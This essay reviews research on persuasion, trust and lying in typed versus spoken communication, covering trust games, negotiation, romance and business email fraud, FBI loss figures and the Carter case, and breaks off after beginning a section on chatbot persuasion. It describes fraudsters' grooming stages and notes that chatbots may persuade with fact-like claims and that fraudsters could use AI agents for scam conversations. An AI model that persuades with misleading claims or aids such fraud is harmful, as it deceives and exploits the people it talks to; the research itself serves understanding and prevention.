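The evidence on conversations, where people can answer questions and respond to objections, is older and thinner than the evidence on fixed messages. *Face-to-face versus computer-mediated communication* (Bordia, 1997) reviewed 18 published experiments that compared typed discussion with discussion in person. Typed discussions generally took longer, produced more ideas and let people contribute more equally. Participants felt less pressure to conform but understood the discussion less well. The findings on attitude change were not definitive.

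Chaiken's readers understood their difficult message well, but they had a finished text and several minutes to study it. People in typed discussions, where comprehension is poorer, have to read and write at the same time, and they miss the small signals speakers use to check that others are following.

One later experiment, *Computer-mediated communication and persuasion* (2008), did find less persuasion in chat. In groups of three to five, 108 students discussed a fictitious reorganisation of their university canteen, either in person or by chat. Halfway through, the experimenter introduced information that came from an influential source and contradicted the group's prevailing opinion. Fewer people changed their minds in the chat groups. The researchers suggest that typing encouraged the central route, so that students weighed the new information instead of deferring to its source.

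That is possible, but the students may have been more likely to miss the new information in a busy chat. They may also have stuck with their group. More careful thought should make people resist weak arguments and accept strong ones, so we can't tell which route they took from a lower rate of opinion change alone.

Guadagno and Cialdini (2002) studied pairs instead of groups, with students receiving an argument from a same-sex partner either by email or face to face. Women agreed less when the argument came by email, while the channel made little difference for men. According to the abstract reproduced in *Is it easier to persuade men or women via email?*, a second experiment repeated the finding and also varied how the partners had interacted beforehand. Women agreed least in the condition with the least social interaction, and men agreed least in the one with the most social challenge.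 The researchers attributed this to differences in how women and men interact. For instance, a man who sees his partner as a rival might find it easier to concede a point by email.

Guadagno and Cialdini published another article on the subject in 2007, *Persuade him by e-mail, but see her in person*. The title is good advice only if the result holds well beyond the people they tested. The same researchers ran the repeat studies, again with students in same-sex pairs, so the studies provide little evidence about how a woman would respond to an email from a man, or about older people who have used email for most of their lives.

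Sassenberg, Boos and Rabung (2005) proposed a different reason why typing might reduce persuasion. People alone at a keyboard pay more attention to their own thoughts and feelings, a state psychologists call private self-awareness, and this may make them hold on to their opinions more firmly. The researchers found that attitudes changed less in typed conversations than in person, and that differences in self-awareness partly explained the gap.

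Typing can also make people easier to influence. According to the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), which Reicher, Spears and Postmes set out in 1995, the result depends on whether people are thinking of themselves as individuals or as members of a group. Anonymity hides the differences between members of a group. If twelve supporters of a football club are chatting under pseudonyms, they cannot see that one is a pensioner and another is a teenager, so they mainly notice that they support the same club. The model predicts that they will follow the group's norms more closely than they would in person. If they think of themselves as individuals, anonymity should instead free them from the group's influence.

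SIDE is therefore consistent with both the reduced pressure to conform in Bordia's review and the strong conformity that sometimes appears in anonymous online groups. It also provides another explanation for the canteen experiment, in which the chat groups may have united against an outside source. But researchers can't use the model to make predictions until they know which identity people have in mind. If the model is right, an anonymous stranger has little influence as an individual but may gain some by convincing readers that they and the stranger are on the same side.

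Small samples make it hard to choose between these explanations. The experiments on typed conversation generally involved students, and closer to a hundred of them than a thousand. With 108 people split evenly between two channels, a researcher has a good chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is roughly five times the larger of the two differences in agreement that Wittenberg and colleagues found between video and text. The 108 students in the canteen study provided less information than 108 independent people would, because they were grouped into at most 36 discussions and people in the same discussion influence one another. If the usual difference between typing and talking is small, studies of this size would produce about the mixture of results that Bordia found.

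### Whether text lacks warmth

A common explanation for why text might persuade less than voice or video is that it lacks human warmth. This combines two claims: that people seem more human when we can hear or see them, and that we are more willing to adopt the opinions of people who seem human.

Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) filmed six people with strong views on three divisive topics, each speaking for one to three minutes, according to Big Think. Other participants watched the video, listened to the audio or read an exact transcript, and then judged the speaker. Among participants who disagreed with the speaker, those who had watched or listened were more likely than those who had read the transcript to attribute humanlike qualities, such as thoughtfulness, to the speaker. The words were identical, so the voice must have conveyed something that the transcript left out.

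That finding matters for how opponents treat each other, but it concerns impressions of the speaker, and people can think an opponent is intelligent and sincere but still mistaken. Text also doesn't always make people seem cold. In Chaiken's 1975 experiment, readers rated the law student about as warm as viewers did and warmer than listeners did. They also rated him more professional than either other group did. The student was played by an actor performing a script, which may explain why the results differ from the earlier finding, since a voice might reveal more of a person's mind when that person is expressing a real opinion.

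Santoro and colleagues (2025) tested whether attentive, non-judgemental listening made persuaders more effective in live video conversations about immigration. People thought better of the persuaders who listened this way, but were no more likely to be persuaded by them than by those who did not. This suggests that making a better impression on someone need not change their opinion. Because everyone in the experiment talked over video, the result does not show what seeing a face and hearing a voice contribute to persuasion.

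A personal story about an immigrant did shift opinions in those conversations. A persuader can also tell a story in writing, although Braverman's testimonials worked better when people heard them.

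## Trust and lying between people who only type

Trusting someone is riskier than agreeing with them, because a person who relies on the wrong stranger can lose money, while a reader who gets a mistaken view of university trimesters from an article loses nothing. Researchers therefore study trust through games played for small amounts of real money. Everyone does well if all the players cooperate, but each player can earn more by not cooperating.

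### Thirty tokens a round

In *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development* (2002), Bos, Olson and colleagues had strangers play a game called Daytrader in groups of three. Each player received 30 tokens a round, worth a cent each, and decided how many to invest alone and how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenters doubled the tokens a player invested alone. They tripled the shared fund and divided it equally among all three players, including any who had put nothing in.

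If Ana, Ben and Cal each put in all 30 tokens, the fund grows from 90 to 270 and each of them gets 90, whereas each would have made only 60 by investing alone. If Cal invests alone while Ana and Ben still contribute, the fund grows from 60 to 180 and pays 60 to each player. Cal also has the 60 from his own investment, so he finishes with 120 tokens while Ana and Ben have 60 each.

| What the other two players do | You contribute all 30 | You invest all 30 alone |
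|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 90 | 120 |
| One contributes | 60 | 90 |
| Neither contributes | 30 | 60 |

A player earns 30 tokens more by investing individually instead of in the group, whatever the others do, but if all three invest individually, they each get 60 tokens instead of 90. A 90-token bonus for the top earner every five rounds made cheating even more tempting. If all three had invested the same amounts, they split the bonus, so a player who held back a single token from the group could win all of it instead of a third.

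The groups played 30 rounds and talked after every fifth one, either in person, by video, over conference phones or by text chat. The results by channel cover only 62 of the 66 groups mentioned in the paper. Chat groups earned significantly less than groups in each of the other channels, and in a questionnaire afterwards they reported trusting one another less. Face-to-face groups cooperated well from their first discussion. Video and phone groups took longer but reached a similar level, while chat groups showed no clear improvement during the game.

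Agreements also broke down most often in chat. Cooperation in the game tended to be high just after a discussion, then fell when one player broke the agreement and the others retaliated. It fell more steeply in video and phone groups than in face-to-face groups, so hearing each other speak didn't fully prevent breakdowns.

Seeing the other players seems to have added little to hearing them. The video groups had a separate monitor for each partner, near eye contact and directional sound, while the phone groups used cheap conference telephones, yet the two did almost equally well. In contrast, a 2003 experiment by Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann found video as good as meeting in person, and both clearly better than sound alone. When players in that experiment could see one another but not talk, cooperation did not rise, according to *The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior*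 (Walther, 2025), a review of 21 economics experiments. Other experiments have found that identifying the players helps by itself, so it is still unsettled how much seeing a partner's face matters.

Two experiments in Walther's review suggest that people can explain a plan well enough by typing, but that typing is less effective at stopping them from breaking it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1998) compared email with face-to-face discussion in a similar dilemma. When they removed the conflict between each player's interest and the group's, the difference between the channels disappeared, so people had evidently understood the game equally well by email. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2006) found that players cooperated less after typing than after meeting, but not significantly less once they could punish cheats.

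Some of that weakness may come from anonymity. Bochet and colleagues didn't let their chat players say who they were, whereas people in the same room can see one another. In Daytrader, the chat players knew each other's first names but had never met and weren't allowed to make small talk.

### How long the gap lasts

Early experiments suggested that trust was hard to build by computer. In *Computer Mediated Communication and the Emergence of "Electronic Opportunism"*, Rocco and Warglien (1996) found that cooperation lasted when people had talked face to face, but agreements made by computer were extremely fragile and gave way to waves of opportunism.

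Strangers who type to each other may need more time to build trust. Wilson, Straus and McEvily (2006), in *All in due time*, followed three-person groups over repeated meetings. Trust started lower in groups that communicated by computer, then caught up with trust in face-to-face groups. Bos and colleagues saw no such recovery in their chat groups. But their game, Daytrader, rewarded cheating and took place in a single session, and people have more reason to behave well when they expect to deal with each other again.

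People who only type can also build trust faster by getting acquainted first. In a companion experiment from the laboratory that ran Daytrader, people who got to know each other by text chat before the game trusted each other nearly as much as people who had met. Even seeing a photograph led to more trust than having no introduction. Not knowing who the others were may therefore have hindered the chat players in Daytrader more than not seeing or hearing them.

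The gap may also have shrunk as people became used to chatting online. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk found in 2018 that groups cooperated about as well after online chat or Facebook posts as after talking in person. Walther thinks familiarity could explain why this result differs from the older ones, but says the question needs more research.

Contributing to the fund in Daytrader involves both trusting other people and being trustworthy, so the game cannot measure the two separately. The trust game, another common design, separates them by giving two players different roles. For example, a sender passes £5 to a receiver, the experimenter triples it to £15, and the receiver decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust and the amount returned measures trustworthiness.

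In three experiments that Walther reviews, senders were about as trusting after typing as after talking face to face. In two of them, receivers returned less after typing. The third, *Communication, Expectations, and Trust* (2020), by Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk, found no significant difference. It used different people in each channel, while the other two tested the same people in both, which may have made a small difference easier to detect. If the two positive results are right, people trust someone they have only typed with about as readily as someone they have met, but that person is somewhat more likely to let them down.

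### Written promises

He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, list three reasons why talking before a game could help people cooperate: they feel closer to each other, they can judge whether the other person is the cooperative type, and they can make promises. Closeness and judgement might well suffer in writing, but people can still make promises.

Bicchieri and Lev-On have studied trust by varying the channel and what people may talk about. They start from a theory, described in *Computer-mediated communication and cooperation in social dilemmas* (2007), that conversation raises cooperation when it draws people's attention to a shared norm, such as keeping one's word, and leads them to expect others to follow it. The theory doesn't require people to see each other. In *Studying the ethical implications of e-trust in the lab* (2010), they conclude that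 the channel makes little difference to building and maintaining trust, and that group size and whether people can discuss the game they are playing matter much more.

In a trust game, people deciding whether to hand over money seem to give more weight to a promise when they can hear it, even though they can read it just as easily. Babutsidze, Hanaki and Zylbersztejn (2021) gave players identically worded messages in text, audio or video. According to Walther, only messages containing a promise won significantly more trust in audio than in text. Video won more trust than text whether or not the message contained a promise.

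In a bargaining game that Brosig and co-authors ran in 2004, most pairs agreed beforehand to split the money equally. Walther reports that the players who moved second broke these agreements about four times as often after typed conversations as after video ones. Their partners had been no more cautious after typing than after video.

Promises to do a favour follow a different pattern. The 2014 version of Conrads and Reggiani's survey experiment had no live typed exchange, so it couldn't show whether people promise less because they are writing or because they have time to think. The version published in 2017 included a chat, according to Walther, and people promised about as often there as in person or over a voice call. They promised less only when they read the request on a form and could answer when they liked. The channel had no effect on whether they kept their promises. Unlike Brosig's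 players, they had no money at stake, so they had less to gain by breaking them.

### A phone call before the emails

Negotiators need some trust even when they intend to bargain hard. To find trades that benefit both sides, they each have to reveal what matters most to them, but a negotiator who reveals too much may give the other side most of the gains.

The first experiment in *Schmooze or Lose* (Morris, Nadler and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs who negotiated by email with pairs who met in person. The email pairs made more complex offers, covering several issues at once, which helps negotiators find good trades. But they chatted less about other things and asked fewer of the clarifying questions that prevent misunderstandings. They tried to compensate by writing explicitly about the relationship, with limited success. A sentence such as "I want us both to be happy with this" may reassure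 people less than ten minutes of ordinary conversation.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked half of the pairs to have a short personal phone call before emailing. Morris and colleagues report in the published version (2002) that these pairs felt more rapport, planned to be more trusting without lowering their ambitions, and got better results. But according to the working paper, the benefit appeared mainly in pairs of a man and a woman.

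Nadler (2003), in *Legal Negotiation and Communication Technology*, tested the same idea with law students at Northwestern and Duke. Each student negotiated the purchase of a company car by email with a student from the other university. In 35 pairs, the students first spoke on the phone for five to ten minutes but were not allowed to mention the deal. The other 37 pairs went straight to email. Three of the pairs who had spoken (9 per cent) failed to reach agreement, compared with 14 of those who had not (38 per cent).

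Failing to agree isn't always a mistake, because a bad deal can be worth less than no deal. Each student could walk away with 12,000 points, or 24,000 for a pair. The best possible deal gave a pair 30,000, but a poor compromise could give them only 21,600. Nadler therefore checked the last offer in each failed negotiation. In 9 of the 14 failures without a phone call, that offer would have left both students better off than walking away. None of the 3 failures after a call involved such an offer.

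Nadler thinks rapport made the difference. People in the same room unconsciously copy each other's posture, expressions and tone, which makes them feel more in tune, while email removes nearly everything they could copy. People do imitate each other a little in writing. Scissors, Gill and Gergle (2008) describe an earlier study in which pairs who typed came to write messages of similar length and with some similar content, but this had little connection with how much rapport they felt.

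The phone call let the students hear each other's voices and learn something about each other. An earlier experiment on electronic negotiation suggests that learning about each other can help even without hearing voices. Moore, Kurtzberg and colleagues (1999), in *Long and Short Routes to Success*, found that negotiations were more likely to fail when the two students attended rival universities and had exchanged no personal information. Attending the same university, which two people can establish in one line of an email, could make up for the lack of personal details.

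Lawyers who have faced each other before also settle more quickly and go to trial less often than strangers do, according to a study of thousands of American civil cases by Johnston and Waldfogel, which Nadler cites. The rapport that comes from familiarity helps honest people make deals, but fraudsters can build it too, and some spend weeks doing so.

### Tone that readers miss

One problem with email is that writers don't notice what it leaves out. In the five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) found that writers tended to overestimate how well they conveyed emotion and tone.

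The last two experiments suggest that writers have trouble setting aside their own point of view. If you email a colleague "great, another meeting" as a joke, you hear the weary tone in your head. Your colleague sees only the words and may conclude that you like meetings. Rereading the message won't necessarily help, since you will probably hear the same tone again.

People who make requests by email make a similar mistake when they overestimate how much strangers will trust them. In both cases, people know something about themselves that the reader doesn't. This handicaps honest writers more than dishonest ones, whose voices might also have given away things they would prefer to hide.

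### Whether people lie more in writing

Experimenters usually can't tell whether a particular person has lied, but they can estimate how many people in a group have. If 160 people each toss a coin four times in private and earn £1 for every tail they report, about 10 should report the full £4, because the chance of getting four tails is 1 in 16. If 50 do, roughly 40 of them are lying.

Walther reviews three experiments that used tasks of this sort to compare channels. Conrads and Lotz (2015) found that more people lied to get the maximum payment as the channel became more distant, but the difference was statistically significant only between people who typed their results at home and people who reported them in person in a laboratory. Abeler, Becker and Falk (2014) found no overall difference between reporting by phone and choosing an answer on a screen, although the most extreme lies were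 more common on screen. Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) found that people were about as honest in a chat with the experimenter as on a Skype call.

Cohn and his co-authors also found that people lied significantly less to a human than to a machine. Typing itself may therefore matter less than whether there is a person to disappoint, as there is in a live chat but not when someone types a number into a form at home.

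Studies outside Walther's review appear to disagree about email. Naquin, Kurtzberg and Belkin (2010) compared email with pen and paper and found that people lied more by email. Neither channel carries a voice or a face, so missing nonverbal cues cannot explain the difference. People may treat an email as less binding than a handwritten note, even though it is harder to destroy. Hancock and colleagues (2004), however, asked students to keep a diary of their conversations and lies, and found the fewest lies in email.

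The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In the experiment, people had something to gain from lying, and the researchers decided how they would communicate. The students in the diary study were going about their daily lives. Many everyday lies are quick answers to awkward questions, such as whether you like a friend's haircut, and people rarely ask those by email. Someone writing an email also has time to avoid the question politely and knows that the recipient can keep the reply. The diary results also depend on the students having reported their lies accurately.

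Nieken and Walther (2024) found that participants were more likely to choose text over video messages when they were being dishonest than when they were honest. This preference could make typed claims less reliable on average, even if typing itself made nobody more dishonest.

Most of this evidence concerns small lies to a researcher about a coin toss or die roll. Walther notes that economists have yet to compare channels when participants lie to each other, which is closer to what happens in fraud. The experiments suggest that distance and anonymity make lying somewhat easier, though they don't show that writing makes honest people dishonest.

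### Judging without a face

People tend to be poor at detecting lies, though many feel they could catch a liar by looking him in the eye. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were more accurate when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see him.

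An accuracy of 54 per cent has very little practical use. Suppose that 10 out of 100 messages contain a lie, and that a reader judges true and false messages equally well. She would catch about 5 of the lies and wrongly suspect about 41 of the 90 honest messages, so nearly nine in ten of her suspicions would be wrong.

Faces affect whom people trust. Walther cites experiments in which players paid to see a picture of their partner, and others in which people considered attractive partners more trustworthy. Zylbersztejn and co-authors (2020, 2021) tested whether seeing a partner helps people predict if that partner will behave well. Participants valued photographs and videos, but only material relevant to the decision in the game significantly improved their predictions. A video of someone saying what he means to do is useful largely because of his words, which a transcript would preserve.

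Centorrino and colleagues (2015), however, found that smiles people rated as genuine were a sign of a more rewarding partner. Receivers in the trust game also behaved better when they could see a picture of the sender, so seeing a face may encourage honesty even when it doesn't help anyone detect dishonesty.

A voice or face can still increase trust without making it more justified. In the study by Babutsidze and his co-authors, audio and video messages won more trust than text with the same words. In an experiment on charitable giving that Walther also reviews, people who heard an appeal gave nearly 40 per cent more than people who read it. Those who watched it on video gave about 20 per cent more than readers, a difference that could be due to chance. If people read nonverbal cues poorly but find them reassuring, taking the cues away removes less protection than a reader might expect, and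 also removes something a good liar could use.

Text lacks these cues but leaves a record, so Ruth can compare Owen's email about his boiler with what he told her last month. When she can check a claim, doing so is much more likely to expose a lie than studying his expression. If he says that he is lonely or means to pay her back, she has little more to go on than she would in person.

A written record helps only readers who consult it. People often accept a chatbot's false claims even though they could look them up, and someone who already likes the writer is even less inclined to check. A careful liar knows what the reader is likely to check and can make those parts of an email true.

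## Closeness and fraud over weeks of messages

Most experiments on trust give strangers an hour or two together, but friends, couples, and fraudsters and their victims may write to each other every day for months. Some researchers think people who only write can become closer than they would have in person, partly because they can't see each other.

### The hyperpersonal model

Joseph Walther, a communication researcher (he did not write the review of economics experiments discussed above), proposed this idea in 1996 as the hyperpersonal model. "Hyperpersonal" means more intimate than the same people would have been face to face. AURA Lab's *Hyperpersonal model* lists the model's four parts as sender, receiver, channel and feedback.

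Suppose Maya and Daniel meet on an astronomy forum and start writing to each other. Daniel, as the sender, chooses what Maya learns about him. He describes the telescope he built and leaves out his bad temper. Maya, as the receiver, guesses the rest. She knows he likes the same books and remembered to ask about her mother's operation, so she imagines he is considerate in general.

Over text, Daniel can spend twenty minutes on a reply that Maya reads in ten seconds, and delete the sentence that sounded conceited. As Scott and Fullwood (2020) explain in *Does recent research evidence support the hyperpersonal model of online impression management?*, he can also give his words more attention because he doesn't have to watch her face or control his own.

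The last part is feedback. Maya writes warmly to the man she imagines, Daniel enjoys being seen that way and tries to write like that man, and his next message confirms her picture of him. After a few weeks, they may each have an inflated view of the other, although neither has lied.

*Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations* (Walther, 2012) describes a family of theories in which people adapt to missing cues or exploit them, and so become as close as people who meet in person, or closer. Social presence theory, by contrast, treated missing cues as a loss.

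### Whether people confide more in writing

Experiments support parts of the model. Scott and Fullwood describe one in which judges rated students' requests to meet a professor as more polite by email than by voicemail, which suggests that writers use the extra time well. In another, pairs who first got to know each other by text were more attracted to each other when they later met than pairs who started with a video call.

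The model also predicts that people will tell each other more about themselves in writing, which psychologists call self-disclosure. But Ruppel and colleagues combined 25 studies in 2017 and found more self-disclosure face to face than through computers. The correlation was 0.21 overall and 0.22 for text alone, according to *Not such fast friends?* (Leckfor, Wood and colleagues, 2025). A correlation of 0.21 means that if you picked one person at random from each channel, the one who had talked face to face would have disclosed more in about 62 per cent of such pairs.

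When Ruppel and colleagues looked only at experiments, the correlation fell to 0.04, which could easily be chance. The drop probably comes from whom people were talking to. Scott and Fullwood note that many of the relationships in the meta-analysis already existed and used several channels. A woman who usually confides in her sister in person will report more disclosure face to face, but she might confide in her sister by any channel. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to channels at random. An earlier meta-analysis of 11 studies, by Kim and Dindia, had found no overall difference in disclosure between channels.

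The experiments therefore don't show that people generally confide either more or less in text. Ruppel and colleagues also found that face-to-face contact had a bigger advantage in how deeply people disclosed than in how many subjects they covered, although the hyperpersonal model's predictions should hold best for depth.

Leckfor and colleagues put 572 American students in pairs of strangers and had them talk for 36 minutes, either across a table or by text message. The researchers randomly assigned about half the pairs in each channel to use questions designed to get people to reveal more and more about themselves, and the rest to make small talk. Afterwards the students rated how much they had disclosed, from 1 to 9, and how close they felt, from 1 to 7.

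| Conversation | Self-disclosure | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| In person, personal questions | 6.81 | 3.25 |
| By text, personal questions | 5.43 | 2.89 |
| In person, small talk | 5.04 | 2.74 |
| By text, small talk | 4.28 | 2.48 |

People who met in person disclosed more and felt closer than those who texted. But the choice of questions mattered more than the channel, and students who texted about personal things felt slightly closer on average than those who made small talk face to face. The researchers expected personal questions to work less well by text but found no significant evidence of this.

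The texters may have run out of time, since typing something on a phone can take three times as long as saying it. Other experiments have given typists extra time, with mixed results. Typists who had 20 to 67 per cent longer still liked their partners less than people who met in person did. Two experiments gave typists twice as long. In one, typists reported more disclosures than people who met face to face, while in the other, observers counted fewer disclosures by typists.

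None of these conversations lasted for weeks, and nobody in them was trying to win the other person's love. Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock (2013), in *From Perception to Behavior*, tested an explanation for why people sometimes disclose more intimate things in text, based on how they perceive and return a partner's confidences. If confidences prompt more confidences, a fraudster can lead a conversation towards intimacy by sharing invented ones first.

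### How a romance fraud develops

For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 people whom criminals had courted through fake profiles on dating or social networking sites. Sixteen had lost money, between £300 and £240,000 each. The interviews typically took three to five hours, and the fake relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. Whitty found that victims passed through a series of stages. These matter because the request for money is hard to understand without the weeks that came before it.

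**Contact.** The victims were already hoping to find a partner, and the profile seemed to describe one. Male profiles often described widowed fathers with good careers, and female profiles often described poor students or nurses. Victims also filled in details that weren't written, much as Maya did with Daniel.

People who meet on dating sites usually try to see each other within weeks. The fraudster claimed to live or work abroad, which gave him a reason not to meet and plenty of time to write. Emails in the morning and instant messages at night became part of the victim's routine. One woman told Whitty that she lived for the morning email, and that her children were used to seeing her buried in the computer. Victims also reread old messages repeatedly, so a single affectionate email could affect them for days.

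Victims told the fraudster secrets they had kept from previous partners. This made them feel understood, and the fraudster learned what they wanted and could afford. One woman, whom Whitty calls Fiona, said she dreamed of living in France. The fraudster asked how much money she had, then offered to marry her, put in the same amount and move there with her.

In most cases the fraudster first tested the victim by asking for a gift or a modest sum. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, perhaps because they want to be consistent. If the victim refused, the fraudster might return to courtship and not mention money for a while. Other victims received an extravagant request, then a smaller one that seemed reasonable by comparison.

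Once the victim was in love, the fraudster claimed to be in a crisis, such as a car accident on the way to the airport or a hospital bill abroad, and asked for a large sum. The supposed urgency left the victim little time to check the facts. Fiona's fraudster asked her for nothing until his crisis, about a month into the relationship, when she sent more than £90,000 in a weekend. Some fraudsters added pressure by getting angry or threatening to end the relationship.

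Victims who had paid once had a reason to pay again, because stopping meant accepting that the money and the relationship were gone. Whitty compares this to gambling, where a near win keeps people playing. For example, a victim buys a plane ticket and gets ready to meet her partner, then hears that he has been in an accident. Each time, it seems that one more payment will let them be together.

Friends and relatives warned most of these victims, who dismissed the warnings. The fraudster didn't necessarily have to cut them off from advice, because by then they trusted him more than the people advising them. Sometimes he invented new advisers. One woman grew so fond of an invented "diplomat" that she missed his friendship after the fraud ended. She had kept paying partly because she felt that the two of them were facing the world together.

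Whitty disagrees with some researchers who had used the elaboration likelihood model to propose, roughly, that victims stopped thinking. Victims asked for boarding passes and official letters and received convincing ones. One asked why an American general would fly with a Nigerian airline. The fraudster added a Nigerian ambassador to the story, and she accepted this. Whitty explains her acceptance by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs conflict, which they can relieve by explaining one of them away. A victim who has planned a wedding will find it much less painful to explain away the odd choice of airline than to doubt the relationship.

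Knowing about the fraud didn't reliably protect people either. One man left a fake relationship after two weeks, when the other person asked for money from Nigeria. During the interview it emerged that he was still being deceived by a second fraudster, supposedly in Romania, who had waited more than a year before asking for money.

The study is limited by its sample of twenty people, mostly volunteers or contacts of a British police agency, who were explaining decisions they regretted. Whitty interviewed nobody who had ignored the first message, so the study can't show how often each stage succeeds or which stages are essential. Whitty's earlier version of the model, in *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam*, had five stages instead of seven and also drew on posts in a victims' support group and an interview with a police officer. The number of stages probably isn't important, but both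 versions include a long courtship before any large request.

Investment fraud often begins with the same courtship as romance fraud, but the money appears to go into an investment, commonly cryptocurrency, instead of to a partner in trouble. Asyalı et al. (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, argue that the criminals gain the victim's trust and commitment and then exploit a wish for self-improvement. This fraud relies less on the victim's generosity, since the victim expects to keep the money and may see the fraudster as a partner who is good with finances.

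### Photographs, flowers and phone calls

Few of these relationships were strictly text-only. Every person Whitty interviewed had seen an attractive photograph, usually stolen. One woman began sending money after she received a huge box of flowers with chocolates and a teddy bear, which convinced even her sceptical friend to believe in the man. Some victims spoke on the phone, including to supporting characters such as the diplomat. A few women flew to Ghana to sign documents. Armed men held them there for a couple of days, but the women still believed the story after they got home.

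Fraudsters seem to turn to phone or video calls when a victim needs proof that someone real is writing. A phone call proves little about who the fraudster is, but it shows the victim that a person is there. Video is riskier for a fraudster whose face doesn't match his photographs. In a few of Whitty's cases, fraudsters persuaded victims to undress in front of a webcam while staying off camera themselves, and some later used the recordings for blackmail.

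Whitty accepts that phone calls might in theory increase trust, but points out that written messages leave a record, which let these victims keep rereading the romantic parts. The interviews show that people can hand over their savings in a relationship conducted mostly in writing, but not how many of these victims would have paid without the calls, photographs and flowers.

### Fraudulent business email

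In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates a work email account to redirect a payment, and doesn't have to build a relationship with the victim first. For example, an accounts clerk gets an email that seems to come from a supplier she pays every month. It says that the supplier has changed banks and that this month's payment has to reach the new account by noon. The clerk already expects to pay the supplier, so the criminal only has to get her to send the money to a different account.

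The criminal poses as someone whose authority the clerk already accepts, such as a supplier or her own boss. The deadline discourages her from checking, as the sudden crisis does in romance fraud. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian man, used emails and forged invoices in the name of a real hardware manufacturer to obtain more than $120 million from two companies, later identified as Google and Facebook. A federal court in New York sentenced him to five years in prison in 2019.

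The clerk can defeat most frauds of this kind by phoning the supplier on a number she already has, because she then chooses whom she calls. Phone calls falsely reassured some of Whitty's victims because the fraudster decided who would be on the line.

### What people report losing

Americans reported losing $20.88 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026), which summarises the annual report published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in April 2026. In the table, the number of business email complaints comes from CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), and the romance losses come from an IC3 brochure. The averages are losses divided by complaints.

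| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | – | $929 million | – |
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $21,000 |

The average business email complaint involved about as much money as the average investment complaint. Companies routinely make large payments, so one email can redirect a sum that an individual might take months to hand over.

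These figures include only cases people reported to the FBI, and CyberScoop notes that an unknown number of victims never report. Shame probably keeps many romance victims quiet. Whitty cites a nationally representative survey suggesting that romance fraudsters might have conned almost 230,000 people in Great Britain alone. A few very large losses can also raise the averages far above what a typical victim lost.

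The categories also sort crimes by type, not by channel. Investment fraud can involve phone calls, video adverts and meetings, so the $8.65 billion figure doesn't measure losses from written messages alone. The romance figure may be too low, because a fraud that starts with courtship and ends with fake cryptocurrency can count as investment fraud.

### Why a tiny response rate still pays

Only about 2 per cent of strangers agreed to the emailed request in Roghanizad and Bohns's first experiment, but a fraudster can succeed even if far fewer agree.

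In an invented example, a fraudster sends 100,000 messages at half a penny each, which costs £500. One person in a thousand replies, so there are 100 conversations. Most end quickly and a few go on for weeks, and the time spent on them costs an average of £20 per conversation, or £2,000 in total. Two of the 100 people eventually pay £5,000 each.

£10,000 − £500 − £2,000 = £7,500 profit

The fraudster succeeded with two of the 100,000 people he wrote to, or 0.002 per cent. If one of the two victims had listened to a friend, the fraudster would still have made £2,500. A doorstep swindler who called on 40 people a day would need 2,500 working days, or about ten years, to approach that many people once.

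Real response rates are hard to find. Whitty quotes a British government survey which found that about 37 million adults received unsolicited communications in 2011, mostly by email, and that a million sent money in reply. Just under half of them were defrauded, or roughly 1.3 per cent of all recipients. The rate per message must have been much lower, since most people presumably received many messages in a year. Police told Whitty that criminals sell one another lists of previous victims, and fraudsters can raise their response rate by buying these lists. One man in the study had fallen for romance frauds more than 40 times.

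In the example, conversation accounts for £2,000 of the £2,500 in costs, so a fraudster who could use an AI agent for it would avoid most of his costs.

### Commonwealth v. Carter

Pressure from someone close can cause worse harm than the loss of savings. In July 2014 Conrad Roy, an 18-year-old in Massachusetts, died by suicide. He and Michelle Carter, who was 17, had met in person only occasionally and communicated mainly by text message and phone. In the weeks before his death, she sent him messages encouraging him to go through with it. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, upheld the conviction in 2019.

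To convict Carter, the judge had to find that her reckless conduct had caused Roy's death. Roy had begun the attempt, then become frightened and got out of his vehicle, which in the judge's view broke the chain of events Roy had started. Carter then told him over the phone to get back in, although she knew the danger, and did nothing to get help. The judge found that this instruction and her failure to act caused the death. He did not find that the text messages alone had caused it. The higher court accepted his reasoning.

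Nobody recorded the call, but phone records showed two long conversations that evening. The evidence of what Carter said came mainly from a text message she sent a friend about two months later. Her lawyers argued that this was too little to support a conviction. The court disagreed, partly because the phone records and her other messages were consistent with what she told her friend.

The timing of the call explains the court's decision at least as well as any difference between voice and text. The texts came before Roy changed his mind and the call came after, when he could still have lived. The same court had already held in 2016, when it allowed the case to go to trial, that words alone could support the charge, even from someone who was not physically present. The judges never had to decide whether a text message sent at the time of the call would have been enough. The case also depended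 on what prosecutors could prove beyond reasonable doubt, so the weeks of messages may have influenced Roy a great deal without meeting the legal test for causing his death.

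## Why chatbots out-argue people in text

A chatbot can shift a stranger's opinion on a political question in about 15 minutes, and in text it now does this better than champion debaters. It can write several times as much as a person in the same conversation, and it fills the extra space with facts, or with statements that look like facts. Charm and insight into the other person seem to contribute little to its advantage.

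### A contest with debaters and canvassers

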